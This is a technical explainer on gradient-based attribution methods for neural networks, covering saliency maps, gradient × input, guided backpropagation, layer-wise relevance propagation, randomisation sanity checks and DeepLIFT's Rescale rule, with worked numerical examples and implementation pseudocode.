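# DeepLIFT, Integrated Gradients and the linear assumption in gradient-based attribution

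## Gradients, Jacobians and what it means to credit an input

Gradient-based attribution methods explain individual outputs of a neural network. Given a network, an input and an output of interest, such as a photograph and the network's score for the class "fireboat", they return one number per input feature, meant to represent that feature's contribution to the output. In a photograph, the features are pixel values, and researchers usually display the numbers as a heatmap. In a DNA sequence, the features are the bases. Zhang, Tiňo and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability*, describe the task as assigning credit or blame, with positive numbers for features that raised the output and negative numbers for those that lowered it. Developers use these numbers to debug models, and a doctor might use them to see which part of a scan led to a predicted diagnosis.

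*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017), which introduced Integrated Gradients, gives the usual formal definition of an attribution. The network is a function F that turns n numbers into one. An attribution at the input x, relative to a baseline x′, is a vector (a_1, …, a_n) in which a_i is the contribution of x_i to F(x). The baseline is a second input that stands for the absence of the features, such as an all-black image. The definition includes a baseline because people who blame an outcome on a cause implicitly compare the outcome with what would have happened without that cause.

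The definition fixes the form of the answer but leaves "contribution" undefined. In their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) conclude that every attribution method makes assumptions, and that each defines importance through its own choices about what absence means and how to measure a change. For a linear model these choices hardly matter, because each feature has a single weight that is the same for every input. Gradient-based methods apply the same idea to nonlinear networks, with the derivative in place of the weight.

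### A layered network and its Jacobian

A feedforward network alternates between two operations. Layer l takes the vector x_(l−1) from the layer below, multiplies it by a matrix of weights W_l and adds a vector of constants b_l, called biases. The results, z_l = W_l x_(l−1) + b_l, are the pre-activations of the layer's neurons. Each neuron then applies a nonlinear function to its own pre-activation. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which returns its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. In *Constraining the outputs of ReLU neural networks* (Alexandr and Montúfar, 2025), the last layer computes only the weighted sum, so a network of L layers has L weight matrices and L − 1 rounds of ReLU. Without the ReLUs, the network would reduce to a single linear model.

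The Jacobian J of the network is the matrix of its partial derivatives. The entry in row c and column i is the rate at which output c changes as input i changes and the other inputs stay put. By the chain rule, the derivative of a sequence of operations is the product of their derivatives. The derivative of a weighted sum is just W_l. A nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately, so its derivative is a diagonal matrix D_l, whose k-th diagonal entry is the slope of the nonlinearity at the current pre-activation of neuron k. Katende (2026), in *A Unified Matrix-Spectral Framework for Stability and Interpretability in Deep Learning*, writes the product in its standard form:

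J = W_L D_(L−1) W_(L−1) ⋯ D_1 W_1

The weights are the same for every input. Everything about J that depends on the particular x enters through the D matrices, and with ReLU these hold only ones and zeros: 1 where the pre-activation is positive, 0 where it is negative. (At exactly zero the derivative does not exist, and software conventionally uses 0.)

Consider a network with two inputs, two hidden ReLUs, one output and no biases. The hidden pre-activations are x_1 + 2x_2 and −x_1 + x_2, and the output is 3 times the first hidden unit plus 5 times the second. At the input (2, 1), the pre-activations are 4 and −1, so the second unit is off and the output is 12. The Jacobian there is (3, 0) times the first-layer weight matrix W_1, which is (3, 6). At the input (1, 2), both units are on and the Jacobian is (−2, 11). Increasing x_1 slightly therefore raises the output at (2, 1) but lowers it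 at (1, 2), even though the weights are the same.

Backpropagation computes such a product from the output side. It starts with the row of W_L that belongs to the chosen output, scales each entry by the matching slope in D_(L−1), multiplies the result by W_(L−1), and continues down to the input. Every step multiplies a row vector by a matrix. *Differentiable Programming for Computational Plasma Physics* (2024) points out that, for a product that begins with such a row vector, this is the only order that never multiplies two matrices together, so it requires the least computation. One pass yields the derivative of the chosen output with respect to every input. However many inputs there are, the pass takes a small multiple of the computation needed to run the network once. *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015), a survey, puts the factor below 6 and typically at 2 to 3, while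 *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) says it is often 4 to 5. Working from the input side would take one pass per input, and a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 inputs. Backpropagation does need more memory, because the computer has to keep the intermediate values of the forward run.

Training uses the same procedure to compute derivatives with respect to the weights, while attribution holds the weights fixed and continues the multiplication back to the input.

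*Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) writes the derivative as a sum over all paths from an input to the output, where each path contributes the product of the weights and the slopes of the activation functions along it. Because the slopes are separate factors, a method can replace them with other numbers, keep the weights, and run backpropagation as before to get a modified Jacobian. DeepLIFT does this with slopes measured over a finite step.

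### From derivatives to scores

The link between the Jacobian and a linear model is the first-order Taylor expansion. For a single output f and a small change δ in the input,

f(x + δ) ≈ f(x) + Σ_i (∂f/∂x_i) δ_i

The right-hand side is linear in δ, with the partial derivatives as weights. The error shrinks faster than δ, so for a small enough step away from the ReLU kinks, the network behaves like a linear model.

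Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, built the first widely used attribution method for deep image classifiers on this expansion. They reasoned that the size of a pixel's weight gives its importance in a linear classifier, so the size of the derivative can play that role near a given image. Their saliency map takes the absolute value of the derivative of the class score at each pixel and, in a colour image, keeps the largest value of the three channels. They used the raw class score instead of the softmax probability, since a class's probability can rise merely because the scores of other classes fall.

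They tested the maps by using them to draw a box around the object in images from the 2013 ImageNet challenge. They took pixels in the top 5% of saliency as samples of the object and the bottom 30% as samples of background, then used a colour-based segmentation algorithm to label the rest. With five guesses allowed per image, the error rate was 46.4%. The challenge winner, which was trained on object locations, unlike their system, reached 29.9%. So large gradients tend to fall on the object, but this does not show that the pixels with large gradients produced the score, and the segmentation step also helped to locate the object.

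Taking the absolute value discards the sign, and the map also ignores how strongly each feature is present. A variant called gradient × input repairs both by scoring feature i as x_i · ∂f/∂x_i. Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016), in *Not Just A Black Box*, justify it with the same expansion. Put δ = −x, so that the step leads from the input all the way to zero, and the formula becomes

f(x) − f(0) ≈ Σ_i x_i (∂f/∂x_i)

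Gradient × input scores are first-order estimates of how much each feature contributes to the change in the model's output between an all-zero input and x. The method therefore has a baseline of zero, even though the user never chooses one. It also applies the Taylor expansion to steps as large as the one from a photograph to a black image, far outside the range where Taylor's theorem guarantees a good approximation.

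### Two investments

The plain gradient and gradient × input can rank the same features in opposite orders when the model is perfectly linear and neither has made an error. Ancona and colleagues show this with a model that predicts the capital C, ten years on, from two investments:

C = 1.05·x_1 + 10·x_2

Suppose the investor put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, for a final capital of $115,000. The partial derivatives are 1.05 and 10. Someone with one more dollar to place should put it in the second investment, which returns almost ten times as much. But of the $115,000, the first investment contributed $105,000 and the second $10,000. (The paper prints $1,000 for the latter, a slip, since its own total requires $10,000.)

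| | First investment | Second investment |
|---|---|---|
| Amount invested | $100,000 | $1,000 |
| Effect of one more dollar (gradient) | $1.05 | $10 |
| Contribution to the final capital (gradient × input) | $105,000 | $10,000 |

The gradient describes how a small change to each input would affect the output, while gradient × input describes how much each input contributed to it. Ancona and colleagues call these local and global attributions. A global attribution still concerns a single data point, and is global only in that it compares that point with a baseline. Local attributions suit a search for adversarial examples, which are images edited slightly to flip a classifier's decision. People who ask for an explanation usually want global attributions.

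Answering the second question also requires choosing a baseline. If the baseline is an investor who put $95,000 into the first investment and nothing into the second, the contributions are $5,250 and $10,000, and their order flips again.

Ablation measures a contribution more directly, by replacing a feature with its baseline value, running the model again and recording how far the output falls. It is also called occlusion when the feature is part of an input. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) covered portions of an image to find which ones the classification depended on. In the investment model, ablation gives $105,000 and $10,000, the same as gradient × input. Ancona and colleagues prove that all five attribution methods they compare give the same result when the model is linear. Ablation is slow on a deep network because every feature needs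 its own run, and its results depend on the patch size, but each score is a measured change in the model's output.

### Saturation

Once the model bends, the derivative can be a poor guide to contribution. Sundararajan and colleagues use a network with one input and one ReLU:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

The output equals x until x = 1, then stays at 1. With a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the output rises from 0 to 1, and x must be responsible for the whole rise because it is the only feature. But the curve is flat at x = 2, so the derivative and gradient × input are both 0 there.

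The tangent slope, here 0, is the derivative at a single point. The secant slope is the change in output divided by the change in input between two points, here (1 − 0)/(2 − 0) = 0.5. By definition, multiplying the secant slope by the distance from the baseline gives the full change in output for any function of one variable, here 0.5 × 2 = 1. DeepLIFT puts secant slopes in the D matrices. Integrated Gradients averages tangent slopes along the path from baseline to input. In this example the average is also 0.5, because the slope is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second.

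Gradient × input also jumps where the flat stretch begins. At x = 0.99 it gives 0.99, which is correct, but at x = 1.01 it gives 0, although the output has barely changed.

Flat stretches like this are common in real networks. A ReLU that is off at the input has slope 0, but its being off can still affect the output. In a small network that Shrikumar and colleagues constructed in 2016, a hidden ReLU falls from 2 at the baseline to 0 at the input, which lowers the output from 0.5 to 0.1, yet every input gradient is zero. The sigmoid and tanh functions that control memory in recurrent networks are also nearly flat at both ends of their range, where a gate is fully open or fully shut.

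A small change in x near x = 2 has no effect, so zero seems to be the right answer to the first of the two investment questions. The mistake is to read it as an answer to the second.

Ablation works in the one-variable case, where setting x to 0 lowers the output by 1, but it can also fail because of saturation. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) gives a two-input example in which the output is i_1 + i_2, capped at 1. When both inputs are 1, setting either one to 0 leaves the output at 1, so ablating one input at a time credits neither, even though setting both to 0 lowers the output to 0.

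### Local linearity

All these failures come from using one slope over a region where the slope changes. A function is locally linear over a region if a fixed weight for each feature predicts changes in the output well throughout that region. Whether a function is locally linear therefore depends on the region. For example, the function f above is locally linear between 0 and 1 and between 1 and 2, but not between 0 and 2.

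For ReLU networks the property holds exactly within each region of the input space. A region contains all the inputs that give the same pattern of on and off hidden units, and it is a polyhedron, a shape with flat sides. Alexandr and Montúfar describe how these regions divide the input space. Inside a region the D matrices are constant, so J is too, and the output is exactly Jx + c, with c constant. The gradient therefore accounts exactly for any change that stays inside the region. But the number of linear pieces can be exponential in the number of the network's parameters. *REALM* (2026), which proposes replacing networks with simpler models, treats the exact division as too fine to interpret and merges regions into groups where the network is only approximately linear. For attribution, the size of the region around a real input matters mainly relative to the distance to the baseline.

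The two-input network from earlier shows the effect of a crossing. At (2, 1), gradient × input gives 3·2 = 6 for the first feature and 6·1 = 6 for the second, which add up to the output of 12. The scores always add up to the output in a ReLU network without biases, because c is zero in every region. Ablation also gives the second feature a score of 6, since removing it lowers the output from 12 to 6. But removing the first feature turns the second hidden unit on, and the output falls only to 11. The first feature therefore gets 6 from gradient × input and 1 from ablation, even though the gradient is exact at (2, 1) and its scores add up to the output.

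## Methods that change the backward pass: deconvolution, guided backpropagation and relevance propagation

Gradient maps of photographs tend to look like noise. Deconvolution and guided backpropagation change only the ReLU step of backpropagation, and they give much cleaner maps.

Zeiler and Fergus introduced deconvolution in the same 2013 paper in which they covered parts of images. They built a second network, the deconvnet, to map a neuron's activity back to the pixels. Simonyan and colleagues showed that the deconvnet is equivalent to backpropagation except at the ReLU step. In 2014 Springenberg and colleagues combined the ReLU rules of both methods into guided backpropagation.

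Let z be a ReLU's pre-activation in the forward run, and let s be the signal that reaches it from the layer above during the backward pass. Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, define the rules as follows:

- The gradient passes s on if z is positive.
- Deconvolution passes s on if s is positive, whatever z was.
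- Guided backpropagation passes s on only if z and s are both positive.

Otherwise the signal becomes zero.

As a small example, we can add a third hidden unit, with pre-activation x_1 − x_2 and output weight −4, to the earlier two-input network. At the input (2, 1), the pre-activations are 4, −1 and 1, and the output is 3·4 − 4·1 = 8. In the backward pass, the signal that reaches each hidden unit from the output is its output weight.

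| Hidden unit | Pre-activation z | Signal s | Gradient passes | Deconvolution passes | Guided backpropagation passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | −1 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | −4 | −4 | 0 | 0 |

Multiplying by the first-layer weights gives (−1, 10) for the gradient, (−2, 11) for deconvolution and (3, 6) for guided backpropagation. Guided backpropagation gives x_1 a positive value even though a small increase in x_1 lowers the output. This is because it has discarded the third unit, the only one through which x_1 lowers the output here.

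Explaining the negative of this output instead changes the signals to −3, −5 and 4. The gradient changes sign, to (1, −10). Guided backpropagation and deconvolution now pass only the third unit's signal, and both return (4, −4). If guided backpropagation multiplied the signals by a fixed matrix, it would have returned (−3, −6).

For the gradient, the input alone determines the ones and zeros in the D matrices, so the same Jacobian applies to every output. Under the other two rules, the ones and zeros also depend on the sign of the signal, so each output has its own matrix. As a result, the guided backpropagation map for the difference between two class scores is generally not the difference between the maps for the two scores.

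### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Bach and colleagues introduced layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) in 2015. It sends back shares of the output instead of derivatives. The chosen output starts with a "relevance" equal to its own value, and each neuron then divides its relevance among the neurons below, in proportion to what each contributed to its pre-activation. The epsilon rule, in the form that Ancona and colleagues analyse, is

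r_i = Σ_j [w_ji x_i / (z_j + ε·sign(z_j))] r_j

Here x_i is the output of neuron i, w_ji is the weight from neuron i to neuron j above it, z_j is the pre-activation of neuron j, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero.

In the example, the output of 8 is the sum of 12 from the first hidden unit and −4 from the third, and these values are the units' relevances. x_1 and x_2 contributed equally to the first unit's pre-activation of 4, so each gets 6. For the third unit, x_1 contributed 2 and x_2 contributed −1 to the pre-activation of 1, so x_1 gets −8 and x_2 gets 4. The totals are −2 for x_1 and 10 for x_2, which sum to 8.

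The pre-activation z_j can be small even when its parts are large, and the shares then become large numbers of opposite sign. Bach and colleagues therefore also proposed a rule that treats positive and negative contributions separately, with weights α and β. Setting α = 1 and β = 0 keeps only the positive contributions:

r_i = Σ_j ([w_ji x_i]⁺ / Σ_k [w_jk x_k]⁺) r_j

where [u]⁺ means u if u is positive and zero otherwise. Two other methods, Deep Taylor Decomposition and Excitation Backprop, use the same rule. In the example, the first hidden unit now receives the whole 8 and splits it equally, so x_1 and x_2 score 4 each. The scores still add up to the output, but setting x_1 to zero would raise the output from 8 to 11, so a positive score for x_1 has the wrong sign.

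### The modified chain rule

The epsilon rule looks quite unlike a derivative, but Ancona and colleagues prove that it is backpropagation with different slopes. To get a modified derivative, they take their sum over the paths p from input i to output c and replace each slope f′(z) with some other number g(z):

∂^g x_c / ∂x_i = Σ_p (∏ w_p · ∏ g(z)_p)

They show that epsilon-LRP equals the input times this modified derivative, with g(z) = f(z)/z.

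The proof works down from the output. Suppose the relevance of neuron j is its output x_j times its modified derivative m_j. Since x_j = f(z_j), and ε is small enough to ignore, the epsilon rule gives neuron i below it

r_i = Σ_j (w_ji x_i / z_j) f(z_j) m_j = x_i Σ_j w_ji [f(z_j)/z_j] m_j

The last sum is one step of the chain rule with f(z)/z as the slope, so the same form holds one layer down.

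For a ReLU, f(z)/z is 1 when z is positive and 0 when z is negative, the same as the derivative. So in a ReLU network epsilon-LRP is the same as gradient × input, as two groups had already shown in 2016. In the example, multiplying the gradient (−1, 10) by the input (2, 1) gives (−2, 10), which matches the epsilon-LRP result. Epsilon-LRP therefore has the same failures as gradient × input in these networks.

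With other nonlinearities the two methods differ. For tanh, f(z)/z is the secant slope between 0 and z. At z = 3 it is about 0.33, while the derivative is about 0.01, so a saturated neuron still receives attribution. The sigmoid function is 0.5 at zero, so its f(z)/z is not a secant slope. At z = 0.01 this ratio is about 50, although the sigmoid's slope never exceeds 0.25. In tests on handwritten digits, Ancona and colleagues found that epsilon-LRP failed with sigmoid units and concentrated the attribution on a few pixels. DeepLIFT also fits the modified chain rule, with secant slopes as its g.

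*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) points out that the rule that keeps only positive contributions does not fit, because it changes how the weights enter the calculation. But for a given input, the rule still multiplies the relevance by a fixed matrix at each layer, unlike guided backpropagation.

### Guided backpropagation and the recovered image

Guided backpropagation became popular because its maps showed crisp outlines of objects, but Nie and colleagues noticed that the outlines hardly depended on which class score was being explained. For each of 10,000 ImageNet photographs, they chose two class scores at random and measured the distance between the two maps. In VGG-16, a standard image classifier with 16 layers of weights, the average distance was much larger for the gradient than for guided backpropagation or deconvolution. When they altered a picture of a panda slightly so that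 the network classified it as a busby, a fur hat, the gradient map changed a great deal while the other two barely changed.

They explained this by analyzing an untrained network with random Gaussian weights. It has one layer of convolutional filters, which each look at small patches of the image, followed by a ReLU and a fully connected output layer. They proved that, with enough filters, the guided backpropagation map approximates the input image, whichever class the user picks.

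For a given patch, the ReLU is on only for filters that point at least partly in the same direction as the patch. Averaging many such random filters cancels everything except that shared direction, which leaves a copy of the patch. Backpropagation adds up these filters, each multiplied by a signal from the layer above. Under the gradient rule, those signals are negative as often as positive, so the copies also cancel and the result is noise. Guided backpropagation drops the negative signals, so the copies add up.

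Small patches matter here because recovering them takes fewer filters. Nie and colleagues estimate that, with colour filters of 3 by 3 pixels, on the order of a thousand keep the error below 0.1. In a fully connected network, where every neuron takes the whole image as input, even 70,000 hidden neurons gave a worse picture than 64 convolutional filters. Deconvolution gave only noise in the simplest network but recovered the image once Nie and colleagues added max-pooling, which keeps the largest value in each neighbourhood.

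Trained filters are not random, so the theorem does not apply to them directly. Nie and colleagues argue that a trained network recovers only part of the image. For example, its first layer mostly responds to edges, so patches without edges are lost. This filtering reflects what the network learned, but it is nearly the same for every class. Nie and colleagues also note that all three methods return the same weights in a linear model, so the usual justification, that the network is roughly linear near the input, cannot explain why the methods' maps look so different.

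### Randomising the weights

If a map explains what a network has learned, it should change when the learned weights are replaced with random values. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They randomised a trained network's weights in stages, from the output down to the input, and compared the map at each stage with the original. This took 17 steps for Inception v3, a large ImageNet classifier. They also randomised single layers while leaving the others trained, and repeated the tests on smaller networks trained on images of digits and clothing.

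The gradient changed, as did GradCAM, which uses gradients at the last convolutional layer. Guided backpropagation didn't change, however much of the network was randomised. For gradient × input and Integrated Gradients, the maps still showed the outline of the bird in the test photograph after several steps of randomisation, and the ranking of pixels by absolute score stayed similar. But with the signs included, the rank correlation with the original map fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. Both methods multiply by the difference between the image and a baseline, which is the image itself when the baseline is black, so some of the image appears in the map whatever the network does.

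In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and trained networks to over 95% accuracy on them, which is possible only by memorising them. For a handwritten zero, guided backpropagation still gave positive scores to most of the digit. They also showed that an edge detector, which uses no network, produces images similar to some saliency maps.

Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) found in *When Explanations Lie* that one part of these results was wrong, because a bug in the code had kept guided backpropagation maps identical when the early layers were randomised. Their runs confirmed that the maps did not depend on the last layer. Nie and colleagues had seen the same pattern. The map blurred when they randomised the first convolutional layer, but hardly changed when they randomised the fully connected layers at the top.

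### Why later layers drop out

Sixt and colleagues found that most of the modified rules then in use had the same problem, including the positive-only LRP rule, and explained why. For a given input, the positive-only rule multiplies the relevance by one matrix per layer, and none of these matrices has a negative entry. They proved that, under mild conditions, a long product of such matrices approaches a matrix of rank 1, which turns every vector into a multiple of the same vector. The later layers then affect only the scale of the map, and this difference disappears when software normalises the map for display.

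A small example shows how fast this can happen. Suppose every layer replaces the signal (a, b) with (2a + b, a + 2b)/3, and two signals start as (1, 0) and (0, 1). Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction, rises from 0 to 0.8 after one layer, 0.976 after two and 0.997 after three. Negative matrix entries can prevent this convergence, because they let a signal leave the shrinking cone of directions.

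Sixt and colleagues tested a six-layer network, VGG-16 and ResNet-50 (a deeper network with connections that skip layers) on 200 validation images each. In one test, they compared the map for the correct class with the map for a random class, using the structural similarity index (SSIM), which is 1 for identical images. The methods that converge scored very close to 1 and the others between 0.4 and 0.8. In another test, they replaced the relevance at the final layer with random vectors and propagated these back through the network. The vectors' cosine similarity reached at least 0.99 for every modified rule except DeepLIFT and one LRP setting with unusually large α and β. Epsilon-LRP did not converge, as expected from its equality with gradient × input.

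DeepLIFT avoided this convergence because the version they tested tracks positive and negative contributions separately but lets each feed into the other through negative weights. When they removed that interaction, DeepLIFT converged too. Guided backpropagation instead fails because its backward pass is not a matrix product.

LRP users had already noticed that their maps were insensitive to the class, and some had switched to the epsilon rule in the fully connected layers while keeping an α-β rule in the convolutional ones. On VGG-16, this combination made the maps respond to randomisation, but Sixt and colleagues found that randomisation mostly brightened or dimmed the same details locally. On ResNet-50, the convergence remained.

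### Replies and retests

Several groups questioned how much the randomisation tests show. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) argued that the result depends on the task. Yona and Greenfeld built images with more than one object and trained networks to predict a label that depended on only one of them. Both the plain gradient and guided backpropagation passed the tests on these images, and their maps highlighted the object that determined the label. In ordinary ImageNet photographs one object usually dominates, so a trained and a random network may both produce a map of that object.

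The most detailed reply was *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* by Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), who included several of LRP's inventors. They replaced the 30 highest-scoring regions of each image, one after another, with blurred copies and measured how far the network's prediction fell. Over 1,000 ImageNet images, guided backpropagation and several LRP rules clearly beat the gradient, gradient × input and Integrated Gradients, nearly the reverse of the ranking from the randomisation tests.

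Binder and colleagues gave two reasons for the mismatch. First, SSIM scoring favours noisy maps. Two unrelated noisy maps have almost no similarity, so a method that returned random numbers would get an excellent score, and gradients in deep networks are rather noisy. Second, randomising from the top leaves much of the network's behaviour in place. The lower layers are still insensitive to the same parts of the image, and regions with large activations still tend to dominate the output. In a ResNet, the skip connections also carry activations past a randomised layer, so the class scores before and after remain correlated. A faithful map should therefore stay partly the same. Binder and colleagues accept that an explanation must respond to the weights, but they would use the test only to detect whether it does, not to rank the methods that pass.

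I think both sets of results can hold at once, because the tests measure different things.

 

A map can highlight the pixels that the network relies on and still fail to distinguish one class from another. Sixt and colleagues observed that the usual datasets have one class of object per image, so a map that always highlights the main object will do well on tests that mask the highlighted pixels. Such maps are useful for finding the object, but doing well on these tests is little evidence that they explain why the network chose one class over another.

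In *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025) extended the image-recovery theory from guided backpropagation to other rules, including the positive-only LRP rule. In their account, these rules all remove negative terms during the backward pass, which pulls the result towards the input. They tested this account against the earlier explanations on VGG-16. Setting most weights in the upper layers to zero damaged the maps far more than replacing them with random values, so some changes to those layers do affect the maps. Starting the backward pass from only the tenth of active neurons with the smallest activations in a high layer gave nearly the same map as starting from the tenth with the largest. This is evidence against Binder and colleagues' point about large activations, but not against their point about noise. Zheng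 and colleagues conclude that the maps show which input information reaches the decision. On this reading, the number at each pixel is not a score for that pixel.

The test is now routine. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, lists it among the measures of fidelity, and Sarpong and Commey call it necessary but not sufficient. New methods can still fail it. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) reports that its variant of LRP was insensitive to the last three layers of VGG-16, and attributes this to the non-negative weight matrices in its backward pass.

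*Playing the Network Backward* repeated the randomisation test on newer models. In a vision transformer with every layer randomised, the maps from an α-β rule kept a rank correlation of 0.454 with the originals, the highest of any method in the comparison. On VGG-16, the correlation for epsilon-LRP was 0.341. The paper also measured how the backward calculation changes before it is turned into a map. It treated relevance as a set of random paths through the network and compared the probabilities of those paths. These probabilities shifted sharply as soon as the first layer was randomised, even where the maps still looked alike. The new weights therefore do change the backward pass, but much of the difference disappears when the paths are summed into one number per pixel.

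## DeepLIFT: replacing derivatives with finite-difference slopes

DeepLIFT (Deep Learning Important FeaTures) explains why a network's output on one input differs from its output on a baseline. Shrikumar and colleagues at Stanford University developed it and tested it on images and DNA. They described a first version in 2016 and replaced it in 2017 with the version now in use. The method runs backpropagation as usual, but at each nonlinearity it multiplies by the secant slope between baseline and input instead of the tangent slope at the input.

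### Multipliers and their chain rule

DeepLIFT first runs one forward pass on the baseline and another on the input, recording the value of every neuron in each. For each neuron x, the difference Δx is its value on the input minus its value on the baseline. This difference can be nonzero even where the gradient is zero, as when a hidden ReLU is on for the baseline but off for the input.

The method then divides the output's difference, Δt, among the neurons below. If C(x_i, t) is the part that neuron x_i receives, the parts must satisfy

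Σ_i C(x_i, t) = Δt

Shrikumar and colleagues call this summation-to-delta. It is the completeness property applied to every layer, not only to the input features. It doesn't determine how Δt is divided among neurons, because assigning all of Δt to one arbitrary neuron would also satisfy it. Separate rules for weighted sums and nonlinearities determine the division.

The rules specify multipliers. The multiplier from x to t is the contribution divided by the difference:

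m(x, t) = C(x, t) / Δx

It plays the role of a partial derivative, but covers the whole step from baseline to input.

Multipliers combine across layers in the same way as derivatives. If x feeds the neurons y_1, y_2 and so on, and these feed t, then

m(x, t) = Σ_j m(x, y_j) · m(y_j, t)

The 2016 paper derives this chain rule from a principle of inheritance. If x accounts for a third of the change in y_j, it should receive a third of y_j's contribution to t. Summing over j gives C(x, t) = Σ_j [C(x, y_j)/Δy_j] · C(y_j, t). Since C(y_j, t)/Δy_j is the multiplier from y_j to t, dividing both sides by Δx gives the chain rule. Software therefore only has to compute the multipliers between neighbouring layers and combine them in one backward pass.

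**The Linear rule** applies to weighted sums. If y = b + Σ_i w_i x_i, then Δy = Σ_i w_i Δx_i, so each input contributes w_i Δx_i and its multiplier is w_i. The bias b is the same in both forward passes and cancels, so DeepLIFT assigns no contribution to biases.

**The Rescale rule** covers nonlinearities with a single input, such as ReLU, tanh and the sigmoid. If y = f(z), then z is the only possible source of the change in y and must receive all of it. The multiplier is Δy/Δz, the secant slope. For a ReLU there are four cases, where z̄ is the pre-activation on the baseline and z the pre-activation on the input:

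| On the baseline | On the input | Gradient's slope | Rescale's slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| On | On | 1 | 1 |
| Off | Off | 0 | 0 |
| Off | On | 1 | z/(z − z̄) |
| On | Off | 0 | z̄/(z̄ − z) |

The two methods therefore use different slopes only at ReLUs that switch on or off between the baseline and the input. At those units, Rescale's slope is the fraction of the distance from z̄ to z over which the unit is on.

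### The modified Jacobian

With these two rules, DeepLIFT fits the modified chain rule of Ancona and colleagues. In the matrix product for the Jacobian, an S matrix takes the place of each D matrix:

M = W_L S_(L−1) W_(L−1) ⋯ S_1 W_1

where each diagonal entry of an S matrix is (f(z) − f(z̄))/(z − z̄) for the neuron in question. The score of feature i for output c is the entry of M in row c and column i, times x_i − x̄_i, where x̄ is the baseline.

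The scores for each output add up exactly to the change in that output. The proof goes up the network one layer at a time. Let Δx_l be the vector of differences after layer l, with Δx_0 = x − x̄ for the input features. The claim is that, for every hidden layer l,

Δx_l = S_l W_l ⋯ S_1 W_1 Δx_0

The claim holds trivially at layer 0, where there are no matrices. Suppose it holds for layer l − 1. The pre-activations of layer l are W_l x_(l−1) + b_l on the input and W_l x̄_(l−1) + b_l on the baseline, so their difference is W_l Δx_(l−1). Each neuron turns its difference z − z̄ into f(z) − f(z̄), which by definition equals the secant slope times z − z̄. So Δx_l = S_l W_l Δx_(l−1), and the claim holds for layer l. The last layer is only a weighted sum, so it multiplies Δx_(L−1) by W_L, and the change in the output is M(x − x̄).

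If z equals z̄ for some neuron, the secant slope is 0/0, but any finite number can replace it because the slope is multiplied by a difference of zero. The proof holds for steps of any size and for nonlinearities that aren't smooth, but it requires the network to consist of weighted sums and one-input nonlinearities. It fails where a network multiplies two neurons together.

For example, the two-input network from earlier has hidden pre-activations x_1 + 2x_2 and −x_1 + x_2, and its output is 3 times the first ReLU plus 5 times the second. With (1, 2) as the baseline and (2, 1) as the input, the output falls from 20 to 12, a change of −8. The first unit's pre-activation goes from 5 to 4, so it stays on and has a slope of 1. The second unit's pre-activation goes from 1 to −1 and its ReLU falls from 1 to 0, so its slope is (0 − 1)/(−1 − 1) = 0.5.

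M = 3 · 1 · (1, 2) + 5 · 0.5 · (−1, 1) = (0.5, 8.5)

The input differences are 1 and −1, so the scores are 0.5 and −8.5, which add up to −8. Using the gradient at the input, (3, 6), would give a predicted change of −3, and using the gradient at the baseline, (−2, 11), would give −13.

M is exact for this step but may not be for others. If x_1 alone moves from 1 to 2, the output falls by 2, although we would expect a small rise from x_1's score of 0.5.

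How much DeepLIFT differs from simpler methods depends on the baseline. Ancona and colleagues prove that, with a zero baseline, no biases and nonlinearities that pass through the origin, it gives the same scores as epsilon-LRP, because every pre-activation is then zero on the baseline. In a ReLU network, gradient × input also gives these scores. DeepLIFT therefore corrects gradient × input in ReLU networks only where biases or a nonzero baseline cause some units' pre-activations on the input and the baseline to fall on opposite sides of zero.

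### Overriding the backward function

Deep learning frameworks let a programmer replace the backward function of an operation, and that is enough to implement Rescale. The weighted sums need no change. For each nonlinearity, the new function looks like this in outline:

```
def backward(signal, z, z_ref):
    dz = z - z_ref
    if abs(dz) < 1e-10:
        slope = derivative(z)
    else:
        slope = (f(z) - f(z_ref)) / dz
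    return signal * slope
```

Here `signal` is what arrives from the layer above. A standard backward function would always return the signal times the derivative. After the backward pass, the program multiplies the result at the input layer by x − x̄.

Captum, Meta's attribution library for PyTorch, works this way. It stacks the input and the baseline into one batch, so a single forward pass produces both sets of values. Functions attached to each nonlinear layer store its inputs and outputs. Each layer can store only one such pair, so reusing the same ReLU object in two places in a network causes an error.

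Switching to the ordinary derivative avoids dividing by a number near zero. For a smooth function, this changes the slope very little, because the secant slope approaches the derivative as z approaches z̄. At a ReLU's kink, the two slopes can differ. The choice between them then has almost no effect on the sum of the scores, because the neuron's own difference is close to zero, but it can change the individual scores a lot if large positive and negative changes in the neuron's inputs have cancelled out.

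Max-pooling has several inputs, so Rescale does not apply. Ancona and colleagues use the ordinary gradient for max-pooling, which gives all the credit to the neuron with the largest value on the input. This can break completeness if a different neuron had the largest value on the baseline. Captum preserves completeness by attributing an increase in the pooled value from the baseline to the neuron that is largest on the input, and a decrease to the neuron that was largest on the baseline.

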